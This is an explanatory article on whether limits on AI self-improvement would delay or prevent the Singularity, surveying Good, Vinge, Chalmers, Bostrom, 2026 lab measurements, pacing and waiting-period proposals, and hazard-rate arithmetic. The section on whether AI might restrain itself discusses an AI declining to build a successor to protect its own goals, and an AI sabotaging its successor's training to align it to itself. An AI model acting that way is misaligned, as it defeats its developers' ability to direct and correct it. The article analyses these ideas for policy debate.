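# Would restraining AI self-improvement delay or prevent the Singularity if some developers refuse?

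## Self-improving AI, the Singularity and the dispute over restraint

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now use AI systems to write code, run experiments and monitor the training of the next AI systems. Some researchers expect this process to accelerate until technology advances faster than people can predict or control, a hypothetical point they call the Singularity. One proposed remedy is to limit the use of AI to build better AI. A single developer may adopt this restraint, a group of developers may agree on it, or a government may impose it.

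The usual objection to restraining AI self-improvement is that some developers would ignore the limit. They would probably be the less careful ones, so restraint might change little except who reaches the Singularity first. The strength of this objection depends partly on how self-improvement works and how much it already contributes at the frontier, meaning the most capable models and the few developers who build them.

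### Good's argument

The British mathematician I. J. Good set out the basic reasoning in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). It runs as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, a machine that far surpasses any human being at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
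4. Those machines could design better ones still, and so on.

Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.

If we accept the definition, the first three steps are hard to dispute. The fourth is more doubtful because it assumes that each gain in intelligence brings a further gain of useful size. If every improvement is harder to find than the one before, machines might go on building better machines forever, but more and more slowly. Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, describes the explosion as reinvestment, in which a mind uses its intelligence to become more intelligent, and he calls the economics of the process an open problem.

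Good's premises concern only a machine's ability to design its successor. A machine with that ability will use it only if it is given the task, along with the chips, electricity and data the task requires. Advocates of restraint can therefore accept all four steps and propose to withhold the task or those resources.

In Good's 1965 argument, the loop starts with a machine that beats people at everything, but a system that is merely useful to researchers already helps to build its successor. A limit that took effect only when ultraintelligence arrived might therefore come after much of the acceleration it was supposed to prevent.

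### What "Singularity" adds

In an intelligence explosion, AI improves AI, so its capabilities grow faster and faster. The Singularity is the point at which the technological progress driven by such AI outruns people's ability to predict or control it. History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* traces the concept to Good's paper, but the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge later popularized the word. He also thought restraint was futile.

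An intelligence explosion in the laboratory might not bring the Singularity at once. *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, discusses what would hold the rest of the world back. More intelligence cannot reveal what a drug does over decades of use, or bring forward an election date set by a constitution. Anthropic appeals here to Amdahl's law, a principle from computing which holds that the parts of a process that nobody has sped up limit the speed of the whole. But if governments and safety researchers need years to respond to a new capability, people could lose control even at a rate of progress well short of an explosion.

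### Degrees of self-improvement

In recursive self-improvement (RSI), AI systems help build more capable successors, which then do the same. RSI comes in degrees, and Anthropic's history shows most of them. Its staff wrote code by hand until 2023, when they began copying short snippets from chatbots. From 2025 they used coding agents, programs that edit whole files on their own, and by 2026 the agents were running code and handing hours of work to other agents. No developer has reported reaching "full" RSI, in which an AI system designs and trains its successor with no human contribution.

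OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had met its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company hopes to have an automated researcher, still under human supervision, by March 2028. For now, people at OpenAI set the research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

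Developers use the term "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) for different degrees of self-improvement, which causes much confusion. Anthropic reserves it for the full version and writes that "we are not there yet". Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, applies it to AI that assists human scientists. An executive who announces that RSI has begun and one who denies it may therefore be describing much the same use of AI.

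### How far AI speeds up AI research in late 2026

Anthropic reports large gains from using AI in its own work, but it attaches caveats to nearly all of its figures. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain because it measures lines of code and ignores their quality. When the company polled 130 members of its research teams in March, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much as they would have without AI. Anthropic suspects that this is also too high, because developers tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. Faster coding has also made human code review a bottleneck.

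Anthropic runs a more controlled test with each new model, giving Claude code that trains a small AI model and asking for the fastest version that still passes the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The speed-up depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, so the result does not imply a 52-fold gain in real training. The comparisons with earlier models and the human researcher are more informative, and they show that Claude can now outdo a skilled person at optimising towards a target that someone else has set.

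Choosing the target is harder, and Anthropic tried to measure that too. Its staff selected 129 moments from real research sessions because the researcher had taken a wrong turn. They showed various Claude models the work up to each moment and asked for the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had ended, acted as judge and compared the model's suggestion with the researcher's. The judge preferred the suggestions of Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, 51% of the time, and those of Mythos Preview 64% of the time. For another 127 moments, where the researcher's move had been strong, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The models are improving at this, but the results give no reason to think that a laboratory would gain by letting Claude overrule its researchers throughout.

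In the most ambitious demonstration, Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two human researchers closed roughly 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best that the strong model could achieve. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, at a computing cost of about $18,000. They designed every experiment themselves, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

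Outside evaluators find a similar split between doing and choosing. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. In March 2025 the figure was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, doubling about every 3.6 months. METR also included tasks that call for judgement. It asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

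Everyday research is messier than a test suite, and horizons there are shorter. OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (November 2026) covers the company's own use of agents. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, and fail at about three quarters of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of trained models. That puts their horizon at roughly a tenth of METR's 27 hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) finds a wider gap at a higher success rate of 80%. He calculates that horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observes in its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. He published little about Anthropic, which has released less data of this kind, and he acknowledges the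 reply that Anthropic may be far ahead.

These findings concern tasks, but AI's effect on the overall pace of progress matters most to the dispute over restraint. The best evidence on that comes from a second METR study, for which METR staff worked inside Anthropic for eleven weeks, until the end of October 2026, with access to internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) sets out the figures. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. The central measurement, on an index that combines many benchmarks, was 1.9 times the earlier rate. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Together, those two estimates imply that without AI's help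 Anthropic would be improving its models at about 1.2 times the earlier rate.

That is a large effect if it is real, but there are several reasons to be cautious about it. The 80% is a guess, and METR called it substantially uncertain. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the strongest evidence.

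Better training methods might also explain some of the speed-up. The research group Epoch AI found that AI progress accelerated when reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer, arrived in 2024. The gains were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the result. Reasoning models cannot fully explain METR's figure, because they arrived during the period METR used as its baseline. But the concentration of gains in these fields is a reason not to assume that judgement will improve as fast as coding has.

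The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is much more alarmed. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), he stresses that METR observed no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, and writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement (RSI) less than a year away. He allows that the estimates may be wrong or that bottlenecks may yet appear. One important weakness of the extrapolation is that it applies a trend in well-specified tasks to a goal that also requires deciding what to work on. Still, METR's report makes it hard to argue that the self-improvement loop is only hypothetical.

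Google DeepMind has made two statements that seem to conflict. In October, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on a new model, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". It also found that AI is automating some components of the work, while people remain involved. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported that Kavukcuoglu, in a Financial Times interview published on November 29, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. Google had released four Gemini 4 models between October 13 and November 18.

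The two statements can be reconciled. Kavukcuoglu was talking about AI that helps researchers design architectures, generate training data and debug new models, and Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, notes that he did not claim the loop runs on its own. AI can be a major factor in progress while the rate of progress stays level, if the remaining problems are getting harder and AI's help offsets the added difficulty. Something may also have changed in the weeks between the two statements, or an executive may have made broader claims to a newspaper than staff made in a safety report. The October finding deserves more weight on the question of pace because it comes from an assessment of that question.

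### The two claims

AI already does much of the routine work of AI research, but people still make most of the decisions. Estimates of the effect on the pace of research range from no significant acceleration at Google to a doubling at Anthropic. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reports that a company named Recursive Superintelligence has raised hundreds of millions of dollars to pursue self-improving AI, and that another, Discovery Loop, plans to use its automated research system first on its own architectures.

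Anthropic itself feels the pull of both sides. It believes that slowing down would probably be good if it could be done effectively, and it fears that a slowdown which merely let the least cautious developers catch up could leave everyone less safe. There is no contradiction in that, since a limit can work on those who observe it and fail because others do not. The dispute is over two claims, and each needs its own evidence:

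- Restraint on the use of AI to improve AI would slow the arrival of the Singularity.
- The less careful developers would not observe it.

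## What restraint on self-improvement can mean

Both claims depend on what a restraint would require developers to give up. Proposals from 2026 range from a two-week wait before a company uses its newest model for research to a stop on all frontier development. They also differ in who would impose the limit.

### What to limit

Developers or governments can limit any of five things:

| Limit on | What stops | What can continue |
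|---|---|---|
| Use of the newest model | Research on better AI with that model, for a time | Training, sales, and research with older models |
| Computing power for research | Experiments and AI agents that need more than a set share of the developer's chips | Research within that share, and service to customers |
| Training runs | Training of new frontier models | Research and sales with existing models |
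| Publication of methods | Sharing of techniques that help others build better AI | The developer's own research |
| The whole field | All work on more capable AI, including work by people alone | Use of existing models |

The first two limits act directly on the self-improvement loop. A halt to training runs acts less directly, because researchers and their AI agents can keep testing ideas on small models and apply them once large-scale training resumes. For this reason, Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, expects Anthropic's recent six-week delay of a training run to gain less time than a lasting 14-day limit on using new models for research. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development and has produced many of the detailed proposals for slowing it.

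One of the group's proposals would shift computing power from capabilities research and development (R&D), meaning work on more capable models, to other uses. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives the example of a company that devotes 64% of its computing power to capabilities R&D and 19% to serving customers. Under the proposal, capabilities R&D would get 19% and customers 51%, and an independent auditor would check the accounts. An earlier version, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), sets minimum shares for other uses, for example 70% for outside customers and 25% for safety research, which would leave at most 5% for everything else. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026), the policy writer Anton Leicht says he thinks such limits are popular because they are easy to measure and agree on, but that they are also fairly easy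 to game.

A limit on publication slows the leader's followers but not the leader's own self-improvement. Lifland and colleagues propose the opposite requirement, that companies publish all the code and results from their required safety research, with few exceptions. A company that has to share whatever it finds has less reason to pass off capabilities work as safety work.

Restraint can also mean limiting what AI can do, whatever its developers use it for. Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* calls the ability to do AI R&D the most worrying capability, because fully automating that work could set off an intelligence explosion. It proposes that an international project hold back the most dangerous capabilities and actively encourage the most helpful ones. This is more attractive than stopping the whole field, but the two kinds of capability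 overlap. Programming skill is much of what customers pay for and much of what makes a model useful to AI researchers.

### Who imposes the limit

A developer can restrain itself immediately and on its own terms, and it can drop the restraint just as easily. Some developers have made conditional promises. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists commitments to halt a model's development if dangerous capabilities emerge before the developer has suitable safeguards. Such commitments don't slow development until that happens.

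*We Must Pace the Frontier*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposed three steps, not necessarily to be taken in order. Each frontier company would admit outside evaluators and give them the same access as employees, which Anthropic committed to doing unilaterally. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, though some of these agreements would be legally difficult without government support. Democratic governments would also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

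Lifland and colleagues would start with the United States alone, which they believe could require its companies to slow frontier development today, with almost no preparation, and extend the arrangement to other countries later.

Some scientists want a rule that applies to every developer. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) recounts that the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings of scientists, called in 2024 for a "red line" against any AI system improving itself without explicit human approval and assistance. Anthropic and OpenAI seem to stay within that line at present, since people there still make the main decisions. Whether the rule would restrain anything later depends on what counts as approval, because an engineer who signs off a thousand AI-written changes a day has, in a sense, approved each of them.

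### Pacing, pausing and banning

Pacing AI development means slowing the growth of frontier capabilities. Amodei writes that it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". A pause halts progress for a time, while a ban has no planned end. Leicht, who favours preparing to pace, considers a pause a blunder because progress might resume later under worse conditions.

People who agree on the danger can disagree sharply about which of these is needed. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects great benefits from it, and he believes people can build it safely. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI developers to someone driving at 90 km/h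 through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He took Amodei's September essay as an offer to slow down to 50 km/h, revised that to 85 km/h after reading the second essay, and thinks the driver has to stop.

In practice the categories overlap. Leicht divides pacing into limits on inputs such as computing power, limits on how much progress developers may make at a time, and "safety gates", which are standards that a developer must meet before it goes further. A safety gate only slows a developer that soon meets the standard, but it becomes a pause for a developer that cannot meet it, and a ban if nobody ever can. Amodei rejects a pause as a policy, but he wants a safety gate that could cause one. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports his proposal to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds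 without matching improvements in safety and security.

How much a gate restrains developers depends on how strict its standard is. Lifland and colleagues give the example of a law requiring companies to keep the existential risk they create, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, below 1% per month. A company that stayed just under that limit for a year would create a cumulative risk of about 11%, which many people would hardly call restraint.

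A rule can also limit the speed of most self-improvement and ban the extreme form. Amodei thinks it would be dangerous for any company to pursue full RSI, and he offers his speed limit as a way to prevent it. Leicht similarly argues that under any legal cap on the rate of progress, a developer that sets off a runaway acceleration breaks the law, whatever methods it used.

### The waiting period

Amodei's speed limit is a waiting period, and Häggström quotes the terms of two versions. Anthropic has adopted the shorter one "as an experiment". For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use that model for research aimed at improving the capabilities of future models. Amodei proposes a longer version for law, which would apply to frontier models with "significantly greater capabilities". It would last perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified agency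 could lengthen it substantially.

During the wait, Anthropic can keep training models and continue capabilities research with older ones. Its staff can also use the new model for safety and security work from the first day, as Parekh (2026) notes in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*. Gould and Bostock (2026) point out in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that the best model already in use is only slightly behind the new one, so they expect even the legal version of the wait to gain months, not years.

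The wait sets a minimum length for one turn of the self-improvement loop. If a model cannot help build its successor until it is 14 days old, at most 26 turns fit into a year, however fast the AI works. A 60-day wait allows six turns and a 90-day wait four. If a company finished a new frontier model every 90 days, the 14-day rule would still let its researchers use the newest model for 76 of those days, so they would barely notice the limit. If AI cut the interval to two weeks, they would always be working with the previous model. The wait therefore restrains a fast loop more than a slow one, which fits Amodei's comparison of it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. But it limits only the number of turns, and each turn could still bring a larger gain than the one before.

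According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), Amodei said that Anthropic might lengthen its wait over time, and that even a short wait stops a new model from immediately starting work on the next generation. Häggström objects that Amodei will not adopt the longer wait without guarantees that OpenAI and other competitors will do the same. For now, Anthropic decides whether a model advances the frontier, and it can end the experiment at any time.

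A law would need more precise wording. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, an AI researcher who posts as annawang (2026) considers how long a wait should last, what it should block and when it should begin. In her version, the developer files a short digital fingerprint of the model with an auditor. Until the wait ends, the developer may use the model internally only for safety testing. The wait would initially be 10 days and might later rise to 90. In an emergency, the auditor could end the wait early for a particular model, such as to counter another AI system already doing damage.

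Because this stricter rule forbids nearly all internal use, an auditor needs to ask only whether an engineer was testing the model's safety. Anthropic's rule forbids using the model for a certain purpose, so somebody has to judge why the engineer ran it. The drawback of the stricter rule is that staff also lose the new model for harmless work such as drafting documents.

annawang would let the developer keep training the model during the wait. If the clock stopped training as well, developers would have a reason to submit fewer versions for testing, and improved methods would pile up in the meantime, ready for use when the wait ended. She also deals with a loophole. A company could make many small improvements, none of which was significant by itself, and never trigger the wait. Her answer is to compare each version with the last model that completed a wait, so that small gains add up.

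Lifland and colleagues suggest a longer wait, with developers using only models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) describes a stricter option, a "freeze", which sets a fixed level of capability above which developers may not use any model for AI R&D. A waiting period eventually lets researchers use every model, but a freeze permanently rules out those above the fixed level, so further progress has to come from people and from AI at or below it.

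### Hard cases

Some self-improvement is so ordinary that hardly anyone wants to stop it. Amodei writes that AI companies have for years used models to make the mathematical operations on their chips more efficient and to write code that filters data. A restraint on every use of AI to improve AI would forbid this. But the same kind of work can become important, as when Claude Mythos Preview sped up training code 52-fold.

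The waiting period goes by the age of the model, so it mostly avoids the need to sort such activities, but not entirely. If engineers use a ten-day-old model to make chips run more efficiently, they reduce the cost of both serving customers and training the next model. Anthropic's wording covers research "aimed at" better future models, so whether the engineers have broken the rule depends on which saving they intended.

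Safety research, which the wait exempts, is harder to classify because some of it also makes AI more capable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method in which people rate a model's answers, grew partly out of work on AI safety. It then helped turn language models into products with hundreds of millions of users. The problem that Anthropic gave its Claude agents, how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, is similar. A good solution would help people keep control of advanced AI, but it would also help developers train models on tasks that people cannot grade. A rule that banned all research that increases capability would therefore forbid much useful safety research, while a rule that exempted research aimed at safety would allow the gains in capability that come with it.

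The publication requirement proposed by Lifland and colleagues is meant to avoid this choice. Auditors would only need to check whether the company had published a project, not decide whether it was really about safety. The drawback is that developers who refuse restraint would also receive any gains in capability.

Anthropic's promise covers its own research, but a model can also speed up AI research at another company. If Anthropic sold a new model on the day it finished training, a competitor could use it to build better AI two weeks before Anthropic would let itself do so. elifland and romeo therefore distinguish limits on internal use from "uniform" limits, which also apply to outside users. A uniform limit works only if the developer can tell which customers are doing AI research. The problem is not pressing for Anthropic, since The Straits Times reports that it has paused the general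 release of new frontier models. The pause helps make the two-week wait effective, but it also keeps competitors from using Anthropic's best models.

### The leader alone, or everyone

Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher and co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, objects to that kind of advantage. In a June 2026 thread that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog, Howard proposed that the laboratory with the top-ranked model should agree not to use it for frontier AI work, while everyone else has access to it. "By definition," he wrote, "this means the frontier doesn't advance." He argued that the rule would also prevent a dangerous imbalance of power. He accused Anthropic of doing the opposite by using its top model for frontier research while committing to sabotage others who tried.

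The claim about the frontier is not true by definition. Howard's rule would let every other developer use the world's best model, and one of them could use it to build a better one, which would advance the frontier. The new leader would then have to stop using its own best model for research, while the former leader could start using that model. The lead might change hands repeatedly while progress continued, slowing only if the followers had fewer chips or weaker researchers than the leader. A laboratory could also evade the rule by keeping its best model off the public rankings.

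Howard would probably not mind the lack of delay. He says in the same thread that he does not want to slow self-improvement and would rather open it to as many people as possible. He argues that, to be consistent, a company that calls for a slowdown and has the best model should start by denying itself that model. That is a fair challenge to Anthropic, and the 14-day wait addresses only a small part of it.

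The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that has campaigned for a pause since 2023, wants a limit on all companies, so followers could not simply take over the leader's work. In *We must pressure AI companies*, its policy director, Mark Brakel (2026), repeated a call by the United Nations human rights chief, Volker Türk, for countries to press companies to limit the use of RSI immediately, "until the research to make it safe has been done". But the statement sets no threshold for how much self-improvement is too much, and every frontier company already practises some. It also names nobody to judge when the research is complete, and the limit would be permanent if it never were.

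Jacob Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public* proposes a rule that is easier to state and treats all laboratories alike. Laboratories could use only publicly released models for internal R&D. Competitors could then buy whatever model the leader was using, and the public could see how capable it was. Brinton concedes that this would not slow development enough by itself. It would also give a company a reason to release a model before its safeguards were ready, so that it could start using the model for research.

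### Whether AI might restrain itself

In all these proposals people restrain the AI. The legal scholar Peter Salib, in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that a capable AI system might hold back for reasons of its own. He applies to AI the worry that people have about it:

1. A much more capable AI with different goals could endanger a less capable one, just as it could endanger people.
2. An AI that cannot align its successor, meaning give it the goals it wants it to have, would create this danger for itself by building one.
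3. So an AI that understands the danger, and cares about its own survival or goals, has a reason not to build a successor.

Salib concludes that self-improvement is less likely than people assume, but he does not rule it out. If he is right, some restraint would occur without any agreement or law, even at a laboratory that did not want restraint.

The third step assumes an AI with lasting goals of its own. A system that only carries out the tasks it receives would improve its successor as readily as it would fix any other program, as Claude already does at Anthropic. A more goal-directed model might decline, but its developer could then retrain it or use a more compliant one. Much of the acceleration could also come earlier, from systems too limited to grasp the danger.

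An AI might also find alignment easier than people do. It could make a near-copy of itself, change a little at a time and test whether the copy still pursued the same goals. Once it could do that reliably, Salib's reason for an AI to hold back would no longer apply. Worse, an AI that cares about its successor's goals has a motive to interfere with the successor's training. Lifland and colleagues favour a long lag partly because it postpones the point at which the AI doing the research can sabotage it and align the next model to itself.

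Competition weakens the argument further. An AI that declines to build a successor cannot be sure that systems at other laboratories will also decline. If it expects one of them to go ahead, it may prefer a risky successor of its own to a rival's, and it then faces the same holdout problem as human developers.

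## Delay and foreclosure are different claims

If a limit on self-improvement works on the developers who accept it, it might delay the Singularity, or it might foreclose it, meaning that the Singularity never comes. These two claims rest on different premises, so foreclosure is not just a stronger version of delay. If a holdout takes 30 years to do what the leaders would have done in three, restraint has delayed the Singularity by 27 years but has not foreclosed it.

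### A hazard rate for the Singularity

Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long it takes for an event to happen, offers a way to make the difference exact. Let h(t) be the hazard rate, meaning the chance per year, at time t, that some developer sets off the Singularity if nobody has done so yet. The chance that nobody has set it off by time T is then

S(T) = exp(−∫₀ᵀ h(t) dt).

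The chance that the Singularity has not happened by T is e (about 2.718) raised to minus the total hazard over all the years until T. That chance is about 90% if the total is 0.1, 37% if it is 1, and less than 1% if it is 5.

To delay the Singularity, restraint only has to lower h for a while, without later raising it enough to cancel the gain. To foreclose it, restraint has to keep the total of h over all future time finite. If the total grows without limit, S(T) shrinks to zero and somebody eventually sets off the Singularity. If the total approaches a finite limit H, the chance that nobody ever does is e^(−H). *Is there a cap on longevity?* (2021), a statistical review of the limits of human lifespan, gives "cure fraction" as the usual name for this chance.

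Nobody knows the real hazard, but suppose for illustration that it is 20% a year without restraint. The median wait, after which the chance of a Singularity reaches one half, is then ln 2 / 0.2, or about 3.5 years. Now suppose that the developers who accept restraint account for 18 of those 20 percentage points, and that the holdouts carry on exactly as before. The hazard falls to 2% a year, and the median wait rises to about 35 years. Restraint only stretches the timetable tenfold in this example, so the chance of a Singularity within a century is still about 86%, the same as the chance within a decade without restraint.

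*Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) explains that a constant hazard is also memoryless, meaning that the chance of the event in the next year stays the same however many years have passed without it. If the world gets through fifty years at 2% a year, the median wait from that point is another 35 years, unless something has lowered the hazard.

The table compares several illustrative paths:

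| Hazard per year | Median wait | Chance of a Singularity within a century | Chance that it never comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.5 years | Over 99.9% | 0 |
| 2% for ten years, then 20% | 12.5 years | Over 99.9% | 0 |
| 2% | 35 years | 86% | 0 |
| 2%, halving every 50 years | 47 years | 66% | 24% |
| 2%, falling by a fifth every year | None | 10% | 90% |

Foreclosure depends more on how fast the hazard falls than on where it starts. *Survival Strategies* (2008), a paper on how a civilisation or a data archive might last indefinitely, provides a way to measure this. If each year's risk is a fraction b of the previous year's, all future years together carry as much risk as 1/(1 − b) years at the starting level. If the risk falls by a fifth every year, b is 0.8, so the whole future carries as much risk as five years at the starting level.

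A hazard can also fall towards zero too slowly to prevent the Singularity. Suppose that each year's hazard is 20% divided by the number of the year, so it is 20% in the first year and 10% in the second. By the twentieth year it is down to 1%, and most people would call the policy a success. But the sum of the yearly hazards still grows without limit, so the Singularity eventually happens, although there is a 35% chance that it doesn't happen in the first century. Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, makes the same point about a civilisation that keeps collapsing and recovering. Unless its chance of breaking out of the cycle falls to zero fast enough, it eventually breaks out with probability one.

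The assumption that the holdouts "carry on exactly as before" favors the case for restraint. If their 2% annual hazard grew by a tenth each year as they improved, the median wait would be about 15 years instead of 35. Unused chips and ideas might also accumulate during a pause and push the hazard above its old level when the pause ended.

### Whether somebody will always build it

Foreclosure fails if there is always somebody with both the means and a motive to build self-improving AI. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, argued that there will be:

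1. Every advance in automation brings a competitive advantage, whether economic, military or artistic.
2. The advantage is so compelling that somebody will pursue it whatever laws or customs forbid.
3. So a prohibition merely ensures that somebody else gets the advance first.
4. So if the Singularity can happen, it will.

Vinge thought this would hold even if every government understood the threat and was in deadly fear of it.

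Vinge's argument doesn't establish when the Singularity would happen. If the leading developers stopped and a follower with a tenth of their chips carried on, the Singularity could still be inevitable but arrive decades later. So even if Vinge is right, he has given a reason to doubt that restraint would prevent the Singularity, but hardly any reason to doubt that it would delay it. His conclusion also requires that the "somebody else" be able to get there, which wanting an advantage does not guarantee.

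Vinge's own essay raises a further difficulty for the argument. He denied that an ultraintelligent machine would be humanity's tool and counted human extinction among the possible results, so a government that believed him would see no advantage in building one. The argument still holds because earlier improvements, such as a slightly better coding model, earn money, and nobody knows which improvement will trigger the Singularity. Developers could therefore do so while trying only to build their next product.

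Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, is more guarded. He uses "singularity" to mean the intelligence explosion, and his argument leaves room for prevention at every step:

1. Within centuries, people will create AI as intelligent as an average human, unless a "defeater" intervenes.
2. Within decades of that, AI will surpass the most intelligent human, unless a defeater intervenes.
3. Within further decades, superintelligence will follow, meaning AI far beyond the human level, unless a defeater intervenes.

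Chalmers counts something as a defeater only if it keeps people or machines from exercising an ability they have. If anything that stops the singularity counted, his conclusion would be trivially true. Some defeaters are circumstances, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of resources. Others concern motivation, namely disinclination and active prevention, perhaps by legal, financial or military means. Because his argument makes an explicit exception for restraint, restraint is not an objection to it, and a person could consistently accept all three premises and campaign for a ban.

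Chalmers considers motivational defeaters the most likely kind, but thinks it far from obvious that there will be any. He also doubts that active prevention could succeed indefinitely. When he discussed the matter with cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy, the consensus was that the American government would not try to prevent such AI, because doing so would make a foreign power more likely to create it first. Vinge reasons the same way. The West Point group had some professional interest in the question, but their view is only anecdotal evidence of what one group expected before 2010.

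Chalmers also considers the reply that one machine smarter than any human, if strongly motivated to create still smarter ones, would be enough to overcome everyone else's reluctance. He thinks this may be correct if such a machine comes first. If it comes later, other machines of similar ability might keep it in check. A restraint that controlled only which system came first could therefore have lasting effects, though he admits that the motives of future systems are hard to predict.

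According to Bostrom's "technological completion conjecture," people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, as long as scientific and technological development does not effectively cease. He argues that neglecting one field only postpones the result, because progress elsewhere either opens an indirect route or makes the direct one so easy that a tiny effort is enough. A world that banned AI research might still make faster chips for video games and better maps of the brain, and each would reduce the work left for the first person to break the ban.

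Even if the conjecture is true, the Singularity will happen only if sufficiently powerful self-improving AI is possible, development continues, and somebody uses the capability. Bostrom says explicitly that people may obtain a capability and never use it, so in principle everyone could know how to set off an intelligence explosion without anyone doing it. Such restraint would probably be harder to sustain than ignorance, since any competent group could quickly end it.

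### Objections to inevitability

Bostrom names two ways his conjecture could be false. Some possible technology might be so difficult that no amount of effort would produce it, or people might never develop a technology that they could, even while research in general continues. Advocates of a permanent ban need an exception of the second kind, and they can point to feasible technologies that people have left alone for decades, such as human cloning.

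Such cases are better evidence for delay than for foreclosure. A ban with a constant 2% annual hazard of failing has a 61% chance of lasting 25 years, so seeing one last that long is little evidence that it will last forever. Demand is also stronger for AI improvements than for human cloning, since AI companies can sell nearly every improvement they make and few people lose money from the lack of human cloning.

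Another objection is that believers in inevitability reach their conclusion only by assuming a constant risk. *Is nuclear war inevitable?* (The Strategist, 2022) describes a precedent. In 1960, the British scientist and novelist C. P. Snow called nuclear war within a decade "a mathematical certainty". Later campaigners compared the danger to repeated coin flips, in which heads must turn up eventually. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that each flip is independent of the last. The chance of nuclear war was lower in 1963 because it had been so high the year before, during the Cuban missile crisis. The article also quotes a calculation by Richard Garwin, the designer of the first hydrogen bomb. If the risk is 1% this year and falls by a fifth each year, the total risk for all time is only 5%.

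The same reply works against "if it can happen, it will". An AI disaster short of catastrophe might frighten governments into lowering the hazard, as the missile crisis did. But AI is a harder case than nuclear war in one important respect, because progress in chips and algorithms makes powerful AI easier to build each year, while a year of peace doesn't make nuclear war easier to start. If nobody acts, the hazard from holdouts will tend to rise, so laws and institutions would have to keep lowering it faster than technology raises it.

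The possibility that the Singularity cannot happen does not strengthen the case for restraint. Vinge took this possibility seriously and thought engineers might fail to automate the design of ever more complex hardware. Computers would then stop improving, and the runaway process would never start. The total hazard would be finite whether or not anyone held back, so a ban would not be what foreclosed the Singularity.

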